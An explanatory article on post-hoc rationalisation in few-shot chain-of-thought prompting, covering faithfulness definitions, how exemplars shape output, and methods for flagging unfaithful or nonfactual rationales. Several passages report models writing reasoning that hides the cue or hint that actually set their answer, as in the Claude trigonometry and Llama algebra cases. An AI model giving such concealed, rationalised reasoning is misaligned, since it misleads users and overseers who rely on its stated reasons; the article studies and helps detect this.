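# Post-hoc rationalisation in few-shot chain-of-thought prompts: fluent reasons for wrong answers and how to detect them

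## Few-shot reasoning prompts and the meaning of post-hoc rationalisation

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, to reason in writing. The user's prompt contains several solved questions, called exemplars, each with its reasoning spelled out, followed by a new question. The model then answers in the same manner. The reasoning text that accompanies an answer, in an exemplar or in the model's output, is called a rationale. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and found that eight handwritten exemplars were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to achieve the best result at the time on a benchmark of maths word problems.

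A rationale reads like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, and sometimes it is one. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model writes orderly reasons for an answer that something else has already determined. This matters because people rely on rationales being accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the rationale being a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

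### How a model continues the prompt

A short prompt of this kind, with two exemplars and a new question, could look like this:

> The red bus leaves at 8:05 and takes 30 minutes. The blue bus leaves at 8:00 and takes 45 minutes. Which arrives first? Red arrives at 8:35 and blue at 8:45. The answer is red.
>
> The train leaves at 2:15 and takes 20 minutes. The tram leaves at 2:20 and takes 10 minutes. Which arrives first? The train arrives at 2:35 and the tram at 2:30. The answer is the tram.
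>
> The Harrow ferry leaves at 9:10 and takes 40 minutes. The Calder ferry leaves at 9:00 and takes 55 minutes. Which arrives first?

A good continuation would be "Harrow arrives at 9:50 and Calder at 9:55. The answer is Harrow." The model produces it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it processes the whole text so far and yields one more token, which joins the text before the next step begins. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

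S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>),

where S<sub>0</sub> is the prompt, S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to add a single word before each loss. The board has to carry whatever the solver will need later. It need not show the calculations that went on between words.

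This explains how a rationale can help, because later steps can use "9:50" once it is in the text. It also explains how a rationale can have no effect on the answer. When the model generates the answer word, S<sub>k</sub> still contains the original question and the rest of the prompt, and the procedure doesn't force the model to take its answer from the rationale.

Explicit instructions to reason step by step have since largely replaced exemplars, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Researchers still use exemplars in experiments, partly because they give every output the same format.

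### Reasons before the answer, reasons after it

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, distinguish two orders of output. In explain-then-predict, the rationale comes before the answer, as in the ferry prompt. In predict-then-explain, the exemplars put the answer first, and the model does the same: "The answer is Harrow, because it arrives at 9:50 and Calder at 9:55." A rationale generated after the answer cannot have influenced it, though the rationales in the exemplars still can.

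Whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer affects accuracy, but not always in the same direction. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning after the answer on maths word problems, the model did about as well as with no reasoning at all, which suggests that the reasoning helped produce the answer when it came first. Ye and Durrett's results on reading tasks are mixed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 56.8% with no rationales, 59.4% with the answer first and 41.8% with the rationale first. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did better with the rationale first on all three of their datasets.

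A rationale can precede the stated answer and still be post-hoc, because the answer may be settled before the model states it. Some of the vocabulary can wrongly suggest that order is the test for post-hoc rationalisation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), for example, reserves "post-hoc explanation" for text that follows the answer, so its label describes where the text appears.

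Post-hoc rationalisation can occur when a question is easy enough for a model to answer without writing anything. If the model writes a rationale anyway, the text may just accompany an answer it has already reached. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call such an answer "pre-committed". Using four exemplars per task, they could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal state before it wrote the first word of the rationale.

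Researchers make such predictions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers*. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this does not show that the model depends on it.

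The usual score for a probe or other detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank cases backwards.

The prompt can also determine the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case where researchers gave Anthropic's Claude a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A hint like this is a cue, which is a feature of the prompt that pushes the model towards an answer without being a reason for it.

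### Five properties that come apart

Language models often give explanations that have some virtues of a good explanation but lack others. It is easy to infer one virtue from another because a good explanation of a right answer has several at once. The ferry question, whose right answer is Harrow, is enough to distinguish five of these virtues.

An answer can be correct even when its rationale is bad. Suppose the correct answer is Harrow and the model writes, "Harrow leaves later, and later ferries are faster. The answer is Harrow." The reasoning is worthless because leaving later doesn't make a ferry faster.

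A rationale is factual if its statements agree with the text or facts it relies on. For example, "Calder leaves at 9:00 and Harrow at 9:10. The answer is Calder" is factual because both times match the question, even though the answer is wrong.

A rationale supports an answer if the answer follows when the rationale's statements are assumed true. "Harrow takes 60 minutes and arrives at 10:10. Calder arrives at 9:55. The answer is Calder" passes this test, although the 60 minutes figure is invented. Ye and Durrett call this property consistency and show that model outputs can be factual but inconsistent. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT correctly gave their birth dates from the source, 1835 and 1808, but then named Atzerodt. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a false premise leads validly to the conclusion, and non-entailment when the premises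 are true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, so plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. "Calder has a ten-minute head start, which is hard to make up on so short a crossing. The answer is Calder" will persuade some people until they do the arithmetic.

Finally, a rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the question ends with the remark that a passenger thinks it is Calder, and this remark changes the model's answer from Harrow to Calder. The rationale "The passenger thinks it is Calder, so the answer is Calder" would be faithful, even though it is a bad argument. The head-start rationale would be unfaithful, even if it read well.

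Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work on the subject starts from that distinction. The meaning of "unfaithful" still varies between papers. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, a step is "unfaithful" if it is not grounded in the document, which is a failure of factuality in the terms used here.

### Right and wrong answers, faithful and unfaithful rationales

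An answer can be right or wrong and its rationale faithful or unfaithful, which gives four cases. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two specialists label more than 1,000 outputs from four models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, counted the labels in the public release of that data.

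| Answer | Rationale | Ferry example | Count, Shen and colleagues | Count, Angdembay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | The model works out both arrival times and answers Harrow because of them | 605 | 682 |
| Right | Unfaithful | A cue moves the model to Harrow; the rationale contains only the sums | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong | Faithful (honest error) | The model adds 40 minutes to 9:10, gets 10:00, and therefore answers Calder | 189 | 281 |
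| Wrong | Unfaithful (rationalised error) | A cue moves the model to Calder; the rationale puts Harrow's arrival at 10:00 and omits the cue | 204 | 233 |

The two wrong answers in the table could come with identical text, including the false arrival time of 10:00. In the honest error, the slip in the sum caused the wrong answer, so a reader who finds the slip has found the cause. In the rationalised error, the cue in the prompt led the model to the answer, and the model fitted the sum to it. Correcting the sum might not change that answer, since the cue would still be in the prompt.

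A fluent rationale for a wrong answer is not in itself evidence of rationalisation. About half of the wrong answers came with a faithful rationale (48% by Shen and colleagues' count, 55% by Angdembay and colleagues' count). The totals differ because the release contains more labelled outputs (1,303 against 1,183), and the split between cells shifts too.

However, the annotators judged these labels from the text, because nobody could observe the process behind each answer. They looked for outward signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanation. Their close agreement shows that people can recognise these signs, but not that the signs accurately identify unfaithful reasoning. The "unfaithful" category is also wider than post-hoc rationalisation. Shen and colleagues classed only 42% of it as post-hoc rationalisation, and most of the rest as reasoning with breaks in its logic.

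Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in an early hand check of 50 rationales that LaMDA 137B, another Google model, had written for wrong answers to maths problems. In 46%, the reasoning was almost right, with only a minor flaw such as a calculator slip or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Most of these look like genuine mistakes rather than post-hoc rationalisations, but Wei and colleagues checked only whether the reasoning was sound, not whether the visible mistakes had caused the wrong answers.

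Reasoning that supports a right answer needs the same care. Angdembay and colleagues show two outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the same algebra problem. Without a hint, the model chose the wrong option. With a hint towards the right one, it wrote a clean derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint, so a reader who saw only the second output would have no reason to be suspicious.

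### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" for two different relations between a rationale and an answer. A rationale is causally faithful if changing it changes the answer, and explanatorily faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Here, "faithful" without a qualifier means explanatorily faithful.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information can travel from the prompt to the answer, one through the rationale and one direct. If it takes the direct route, the rationale may fit the answer perfectly without affecting it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning as computation from reasoning as rationalisation, and classifies a rationale as rationalisation when it plays no causal role.

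That contrast is too simple for some models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. It kept the cases in which the model switched to that option, checked whether the rationale cited the cue as a reason, and measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each step of the rationale. In two small models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, confidence in the planted answer often rose during the rationale, even though the cue was never cited. The rationale was helping to produce the answer while leaving out the reason for it. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, sometimes showed the reverse pattern, in which the rationale cited the cue but confidence was high from the start and barely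 changed.

Each kind of faithfulness can therefore occur without the other, so a test for one is not a test for the other. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat causal influence as the weaker standard. A rationale whose steps affect the answer gives partial transparency, but to be faithful it must also be complete, disclosing every factor that mattered. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but concede that this cannot be a strict requirement, because a model may really have reasoned badly. If soundness were required, a rationale that accurately reported bad reasoning would count as unfaithful.

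Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure whether a model's choice of each step in a rationale depends on the earlier steps that justify it. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that suffice to justify it, then estimate how much the model's choice depends on those steps and how much on other earlier text that the argument does not present as support. Summed over the whole output, these quantities are D<sub>2</sub> and D<sub>1</sub> respectively, and the unfaithful share is D<sub>1</sub> / (D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub>). On mathematical and multi-step reading tasks, this share had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right. By contrast, Shen and colleagues' human labellers marked 52% of wrong answers unfaithful, against 23% of right ones.

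The methods probably disagree partly because they can detect different things. Liu and colleagues' calculation holds the question fixed and measures how the steps that follow depend on each other, so it should mostly miss a cue in the prompt that affects the answer directly. Human annotators can spot a break in the argument fairly easily, but they have to guess whether it produced the answer.

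## What a model copies from the worked examples

Honest and rationalised errors can look alike partly because the model copies much of a rationale's appearance from the prompt. The worked examples provide a layout, a typical length, connecting phrases, an order of steps and a standard closing phrase. A model can reproduce all of these without a sound argument. Whether it also reproduces the quality of the reasoning depends on the task and the model.

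### Layout, wording and order

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed one feature of the exemplars at a time, mainly using PaLM-62B, a smaller version of the Google model that Wei and colleagues used. When they rewrote the rationales in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, the model wrote sentences like "A baseball player Bryce Harper is". They also tried rationales that didn't match their questions, with toys in the question and cookies in the reasoning. The model often copied the mismatch, reasoning, for example, about sweaters when the question was about apples. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a standard benchmark of school maths word problems, fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, which was still higher than the 10.1% it scored with no rationales.

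Models also copy the length of the worked examples. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on primary-school material and then gave it three handwritten solutions per type of problem. Its answers became shorter, like the exemplars. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) varied the length deliberately and found that longer exemplar rationales raised accuracy on several datasets, while shorter ones lowered it even when they kept the key information. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the number of steps the model then writes itself.

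The closing phrase is the easiest feature to measure, because grading programs rely on it. GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash signs and a number. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, one exemplar in this format. The grading program found no valid answer in 96.5% of the outputs, and the model scored 3.0%. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its final answer separately, the same solutions scored 86.9%. With sixteen exemplars, the program's score rose to 81.1%, while the score from asking fell to 84.5%. The extra exemplars had mostly taught the model to use the answer format, although the program's scores alone would suggest that they had improved its maths.

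The answer format also affects whether exemplars on one subject help with another. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), common-sense exemplars with multiple-choice answers substantially improved results on multiple-choice maths questions, but helped much less on arithmetic questions with a different type of answer.

Without worked examples to set the order, a model may answer before it reasons. Pushkin and colleagues show Llama-3.1-8B doing this on a problem about how much water is in a mixture of fruit drinks. The right answer is 15 litres, but the model opened with "16 liters". It then correctly worked out that 6 + 9 = 15, but kept adding meaningless steps and ended by reaffirming 16. The model's commitment to the wrong answer is visible because it stated that answer first.

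On the full GSM8K dataset, exemplars drawn from it raised this model's accuracy from 67.3% to about 80%. With no exemplars, starting the model's response with "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy to 81.4%. The exemplars therefore probably helped this model mainly by getting it to reason before answering, and the particular solutions they contained added little.

### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

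If exemplars mainly convey form, bad reasoning in them should do little harm. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested this on maths word problems and multi-step factual questions. The researchers rewrote every exemplar's rationale by hand so that it stayed on the subject and ended in the right answer, but its steps did not validly lead to that answer.

In one worked example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many they have left after eating 35. A valid rationale adds 32 and 42, subtracts 35 and gets 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6 to get 39. Nothing in the problem explains the 6, but without it the answer would be wrong.

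Prompts with invalid reasoning in their exemplars achieved 80 to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid exemplars, and the models still wrote coherent rationales. That percentage is a share of the total score, not of the improvement over prompts without rationales. If valid exemplars raised accuracy from 20% to 50%, 85% of that performance would be 42.5% accuracy, which keeps three-quarters of the gain.

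The study divides a rationale into "bridging objects", the numbers or names the argument uses, and "language templates", the wording that connects them. Performance suffered more when these were irrelevant to the question or in the wrong order than when the reasoning was merely invalid.

That study tested models from 2022, so its figures are out of date. Critics also objected that the early experiments covered only a few easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test with OpenAI's Codex on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen for their difficulty. One of their invalid rationales begins, "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." On average, Codex did slightly worse with invalid exemplars than with valid ones, but better than with exemplars that gave only answers. Results varied widely between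 tasks, and the researchers could afford to test only one model.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) similarly found that adding many errors to the demonstration left GPT-4's accuracy roughly unchanged on shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

Training on worked examples, which changes the model itself, shows a similar pattern. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,618 long solutions, which raised its average score across four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. The model still averaged 63.1% when trained on solutions that ended in wrong answers, and 62.0% when 70% of the digits were replaced with random ones. Shuffling all the reasoning steps eliminated the gain, leaving the average at 56.1%. Replacing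 every digit reduced it to 2.7%, so even in training a model can't learn from form alone.

Rationales called "invalid" in these comparisons can still contain correct steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a solution with a wrong final answer usually mixes correct and incorrect steps, so training on such solutions still shows the model plenty of good reasoning. The chocolate rationale is a stricter test because the researchers removed nearly all the valid reasoning, but its sums are correct and the exemplar ends in the right answer.

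### Exemplars and newer models

Exemplars matter less for strong recent models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The study first corrected a flaw in answer extraction, of the kind that gave Qwen2.5-7B its 3.0%. Such a flaw makes exemplars look more useful than they are, because they teach the format that the grader recognises. After the correction, exemplars still helped weaker models but no longer improved the reasoning of strong ones. Their main effect on strong models was to align the output format, and Qwen2.5 still performed well when the researchers added noise to the exemplars.

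Pushkin and colleagues found that exemplars could lower accuracy. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in maths, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when given only the problem and at most 74.2% with exemplars from the dataset. With exemplars it had generated itself, it scored between 81.6% and 83.6%. The drop therefore seems to come largely from imitating a style other than its own. The researchers tested three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and chose the exemplars at random.

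Better exemplars don't necessarily solve the problem. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five reasoning models, which are trained to write long solutions before answering. For each test question, they gave the models the most closely related problems from a large collection, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model of the time. Accuracy fell in all five. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35.

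Part of the reason was that the model copied from the exemplars. In one case the exemplar and the new question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The exemplar split them into two groups that each summed to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The model carried the split over to a question about divisibility by 22, stating that the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18. The two sums do have to be 18 in that problem, so a reader who checked only that line would have found no error. But the model ignored the requirement that the last digit be even.

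Wang and colleagues write the process as

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D),

where x is the question, D the exemplars, z the rationale and y the answer. The D in the second factor is the direct route from prompt to answer. To block it, the researchers let the model write its rationale with the exemplar present, then removed the exemplar before it gave the answer. This recovered some accuracy but didn't reach the level without exemplars.

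In a more elaborate procedure, the model compared the two problems, extracted a general strategy, and solved the new problem without seeing the exemplar's reasoning. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%. Exemplars can evidently contain useful ideas that a model fails to use when it can copy the wording.

Training for reasoning may still help a model make sense of imperfect exemplars. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), reasoning models did better than other models of similar size when both received exemplars from a dataset. Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with this because they compared each reasoning model's performance with and without exemplars.

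### Rationales written towards a known answer

Whoever writes an exemplar usually knows its answer already, so the rationale may itself be a post-hoc rationalisation, written to reach an answer taken from a key. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible cases while preparing their valid prompts. For at least three of the 23 tasks, the published, human-written exemplars reached right answers through wrong steps. One replaced −41 with −61 partway through, multiplied it by −3 and gave 123, which is the right answer to the original problem, although −61 times −3 is 183. A writer calculating from the line above would not have got 123, but a typing error would look the same.

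Models can write exemplars too. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) has a model write rationales and answers without seeing the right answers, then uses known labels to discard examples with wrong answers. This filter keeps a bad rationale if it reaches the right answer. Pushkin and colleagues selected exemplars in the same way and noticed that some had right answers but incomplete reasoning. Filtering these out and trimming stray text after the solutions changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 and Mathstral by no more than 0.6 points.

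A more direct method is to give the model a question and a fixed answer and ask for reasoning that connects them. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies this method. The resulting rationales can serve as training data for other models, but a model trained on them learns from reasoning written with the answer in view and later has to reason without it. The study measures how strongly the visible answer anchors a rationale's vocabulary, the path its reasoning takes, and the probabilities the model assigns as it writes.

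Trying to prevent rationalisation by telling the model not to mention the answer backfires, according to the reverse-generation study. The model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, which the study calls "ironic monitoring", so the answer continues to influence the text. The rationale no longer mentions the answer but is still highly rationalised. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, which supplies the correct answer, asks for reasoning that "logically leads to the given answer", and forbids mentioning that answer in the reasoning.

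The study's remedy separates the structure of the reasoning from its content. The model first writes an abstract skeleton of the steps and then follows it to write the rationale, so that the plan guides the text more than the answer does. In another version, a teacher model learns to work this way and other models train on its rationales, which produces larger gains in their later performance. This approach can make a rationale less dependent on the answer, but the rationale still doesn't show how the model found the answer, because the model never had to find it.

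The same technique works for wrong answers. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a model had to write the reasoning a student might use to reach a specified wrong answer. In one problem, about a package of plastic spoons, the right answer was 10 and the specified answer was 4. The model set up the equation and correctly got 10, then added that "the package size was 10-6=4 spoons". The 6 doesn't appear in the problem. Like the 6 in the chocolate rationale, it is the difference between the number the model had reached and the number it had to reach.

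### Good form as evidence of valid reasoning

If a model can pick up the form of good reasoning from examples that lack its substance, then good form is weak evidence of valid reasoning. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds(valid | good form) = odds(valid) × P(good form | valid) / P(good form | invalid).

Suppose the exemplars lead a model to lay out 98% of its valid rationales and 93% of its invalid ones well. Good layout then multiplies the odds that a rationale is valid by only 1.05. Bad layout would be more informative, since it is 3.5 times as common among invalid rationales as among valid ones. Most well-laid-out rationales may still be valid, but their layout is only weak evidence of that.

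One objection is that the experiments with invalid exemplars are irrelevant here. Accuracy may have stayed high because the models could already solve the problems. The exemplars would then only prompt a model to write out a solution, and its reasoning would be sound despite the errors in them. Testing this objection requires a task that the model can't do unaided.

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* They gave GPT-3.5 three exemplars and inserted wrong steps into the rationales, leaving the original steps and the right answers in place. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the inserted steps included sums like 5 + 9 = 14. In the condition with many wrong steps, about six of every fourteen steps in the maths rationales were inserted ones. The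 table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | No exemplars | Clean rationales | Few wrong steps | Many wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| Addition in base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Turning commands into action codes | 8.8 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
| Working out family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 28.3 |

The two addition tasks support the objection. GPT-3.5 could barely do them unaided, clean rationales helped a great deal, and enough wrong steps removed the whole benefit. In base 9, swapping complete rationales between exemplars did much less damage, leaving accuracy at 34.5%. Each question then had the wrong rationale, but the prompt still showed a correct procedure. The model apparently needed the exemplars to show it the method, so their validity mattered.

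The LittleLearner results also fit. Li, Zeller and colleagues knew what their model had been trained on, and they found that exemplars modestly improved its performance on primary-school maths but not on harder material. The exemplars helped that model use abilities it already had, without adding new ones.

But prior ability doesn't explain everything. GPT-3.5 could answer a fair share of the family-relation questions unaided, yet wrong steps in the exemplars lowered its accuracy below that level. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh saw a larger drop when models had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. PaLM-62B scored 71.1% without rationales, 93.7% with good ones, and 46.0% when the exemplars named the wrong sport for the activity. In the same study, wrong equations reduced GSM8K accuracy only from 27.4% to 24.4%.

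The difference may come from how the answer depends on the rationale. In the sports task, the answer is yes exactly when the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport, so a rationale that names the wrong sport contradicts the rule the exemplars are meant to show. The exemplars' answers were right in all these tests. Wrong labels and hidden patterns among the answers mislead models in other ways.

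Invalid reasoning can be useful if the model can tell that it is invalid. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) proposes exemplars that pair a valid rationale with an invalid one, to show the model which mistakes to avoid. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this by adding one clean exemplar to the corrupted ones. In base 9 with many wrong steps, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 30.7%. The clean exemplar alone gave 24.8%, so most of the gain could have come from it rather than from the contrast. Zhou and colleagues also had the model rewrite each corrupted rationale on the pattern of the clean one before using it. With several attempts at each question and a vote on the answer, this method reached 48.4%.

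The objection therefore explains much of why accuracy survives bad exemplars, but it doesn't make good form reliable evidence of sound reasoning. In the training experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, one model learned from solutions with 67% of the reasoning steps deleted. After training, it used phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "wait" and "let me think again", 45 times as often as before, and its outputs were nine times as long. Its average accuracy fell by about three points, to 53.5%.

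## Rationales that invent facts, and their use as a warning of a wrong answer

Good form is weak evidence of sound reasoning, so a reader has to check what a rationale states. Ye and Durrett did this in the first close study of unreliable rationales in few-shot prompts. They chose tasks in which the model answers from a text in the prompt, so that readers can check the rationale against that text. Many rationales contained statements that the text didn't support. These statements can serve as a warning, because answers that came with them were more likely to be wrong.

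### Three reading tasks and four models

The simplest dataset, SYNTH, consists of artificial passages about people, with questions that require combining two statements. A question in this style would be:

> Anna visits Ben. Carl visits Dora. Ben is a nurse. Dora is a pilot. Who visits a nurse?

The answer is Anna, and a complete rationale is "Anna visits Ben and Ben is a nurse." Since every statement follows a fixed pattern, a program can check a rationale exactly.

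The other two datasets use natural language. E-SNLI labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and includes human-written explanations. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and the adversarial version adds misleading paragraphs that resemble the relevant ones.

Ye and Durrett tested Meta's OPT-175B and three OpenAI models, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. They prompted each model to answer without a rationale, to answer and then give a rationale (predict-then-explain), and to give a rationale and then answer (explain-then-predict). Rationales gave the three weaker models small to moderate gains at best, while text-davinci-002 benefited more. All four models are long obsolete, so these results are less relevant today than the analysis of what the rationales contained.

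### False statements that fit the answer

In one example about manga, the rationale gives the figure "64 chapters", which appears in the supplied text but describes a different book. A reader couldn't detect this error from the rationale alone and would have to find the figure in the source and check which book it describes.

In the birth-date example described earlier, by contrast, the dates are correct but the answer contradicts them, so a reader can find the mistake from the output alone.

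A rationale that is false but supports its answer is therefore the more deceptive of the two, because readers can most easily check whether the conclusion follows, and it does. In the SYNTH passage above, "Carl visits Dora and Dora is a nurse, so the answer is Carl" is a valid argument from a false premise.

How often this happened depended on the order of output. The table gives the figures for InstructGPT on SYNTH. The last column is calculated from the other two.

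| Output order | Rationale supports the answer | Rationale is factual | Supports the answer but is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 95.2% | 51.6% | 43.6% to 48.4% |
| Rationale first | 64.8% | 72.8% | at most 27.2% |

When the answer came before the rationale, 95.2% of rationales supported the answer but only 51.6% were factual, so at least 43.6% supported the answer and were false. When the rationale came first, only 27.2% were false, whether or not they supported the answer.

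This likely happens because the model fits what it writes second to what it wrote first. Once an answer is in the text, a rationale that leads to it is a natural continuation, even if that means changing a fact. When the rationale comes first, there is no stated answer to justify, so the model stays closer to the source, but it may then fail to draw the right conclusion.

A false statement in a rationale cannot have caused a wrong answer if the model wrote the answer first. If the statement came first, it may have caused the error, and the rationale would then not be post-hoc, but checking the statement against the passage can't confirm this.

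### From false statements to better answers

In these tasks, the source determines a single right answer. If every statement in a rationale is true and the answer follows from them, the answer must be right. So a wrong answer's rationale must contain a false statement, fail to support the answer, or both. When nearly all rationales support their answers, as InstructGPT's did when it gave the answer first, nearly all wrong answers must have rationales that contain false statements.

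A false rationale doesn't always mean a wrong answer, since a model can invent a reason for a right one. For example, the rationale "Anna visits Dora and Dora is a nurse" contains two false statements but leads to the right name. A false rationale is still a reason to suspect the answer, but a weaker one if the model often invents reasons for right answers.

On SYNTH, a nonfactual rationale was a strong sign of a wrong answer. When Ye and Durrett rejected candidate answers with such rationales, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%, eliminating nearly half of the errors without any change to the model. However, they had to check every rationale exactly, which is possible only because SYNTH's passages are so regular.

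For natural language they needed an approximation, and they used word overlap. For each sentence in the rationale, the method finds the part of the source that shares the most words with it and calculates what fraction of the sentence's words appear there. The weakest sentence sets the score for the whole rationale:

v = min<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |E<sub>i</sub> ∩ P<sub>j</sub>| / |E<sub>i</sub>|,

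where E<sub>i</sub> is the set of words in sentence i of the rationale and P<sub>j</sub> is the set of words in part j of the source. Taking the minimum makes sense because one invented premise is enough to ruin an argument.

A low score doesn't prove that a rationale is false, so the method doesn't simply reject it. Instead, a small model called a calibrator combines the score with the language model's own confidence:

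p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

On E-SNLI, p lists the language model's probabilities for the three possible labels, and [p; v] is that list with the overlap score v added at the end. The researchers fit W, a table of weights, and b, a list of constants, to examples with known answers. Softmax turns the resulting numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by the total.

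Suppose the language model gives "follows" a probability of 0.5, "neither" 0.4 and "contradicts" 0.1. Suppose also that the fitted calibrator multiplies each probability by 4, then adds 2v − 1.5 to the result for "follows" only. These weights are invented for illustration.

| Overlap score v | Numbers before softmax | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
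| 0.3 | 1.1, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The calibrator keeps the original answer and raises its confidence in it when the rationale is well grounded, but switches to "neither" when the rationale is poorly grounded. The language model's probabilities are the same in both rows, so the change comes from the rationale alone.

With three labels, the calibrator has only 15 parameters to fit, twelve in W and three in b, so a handful of examples beyond those in the prompt was enough to train it. This was useful in 2022, when prompts were short and extra examples often wouldn't fit in them.

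Answers in adversarial HotpotQA can be any phrase, so the calibrator has no fixed set of labels to choose from. It can still estimate whether the model's answer is right, which lets a system withhold doubtful answers. Ye and Durrett found that the calibrator improved InstructGPT's performance on both natural-language datasets. The gain came from a crude measure of factuality, which suggests the signal was fairly robust.

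### Tests on newer models

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) published the closest recent counterpart to the original analysis, *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*. They collected 2,598 answers from three open models (two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and one from Mistral's Ministral 3) to questions that required combining facts from supplied passages. They first removed questions whose passages didn't establish a single answer. Human annotators judged whether the passages and earlier steps supported each step, and whether the reasoning as a whole led to the answer.

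The newer models did much better than InstructGPT, although the tasks differ. About 95% of their rationales supported the answer, and 79.3% contained no unsupported step. But 199 of the 484 wrong answers still came with reasoning that addressed the question and supported the answer. A reader who checked the argument in these cases without the passages would find nothing wrong.

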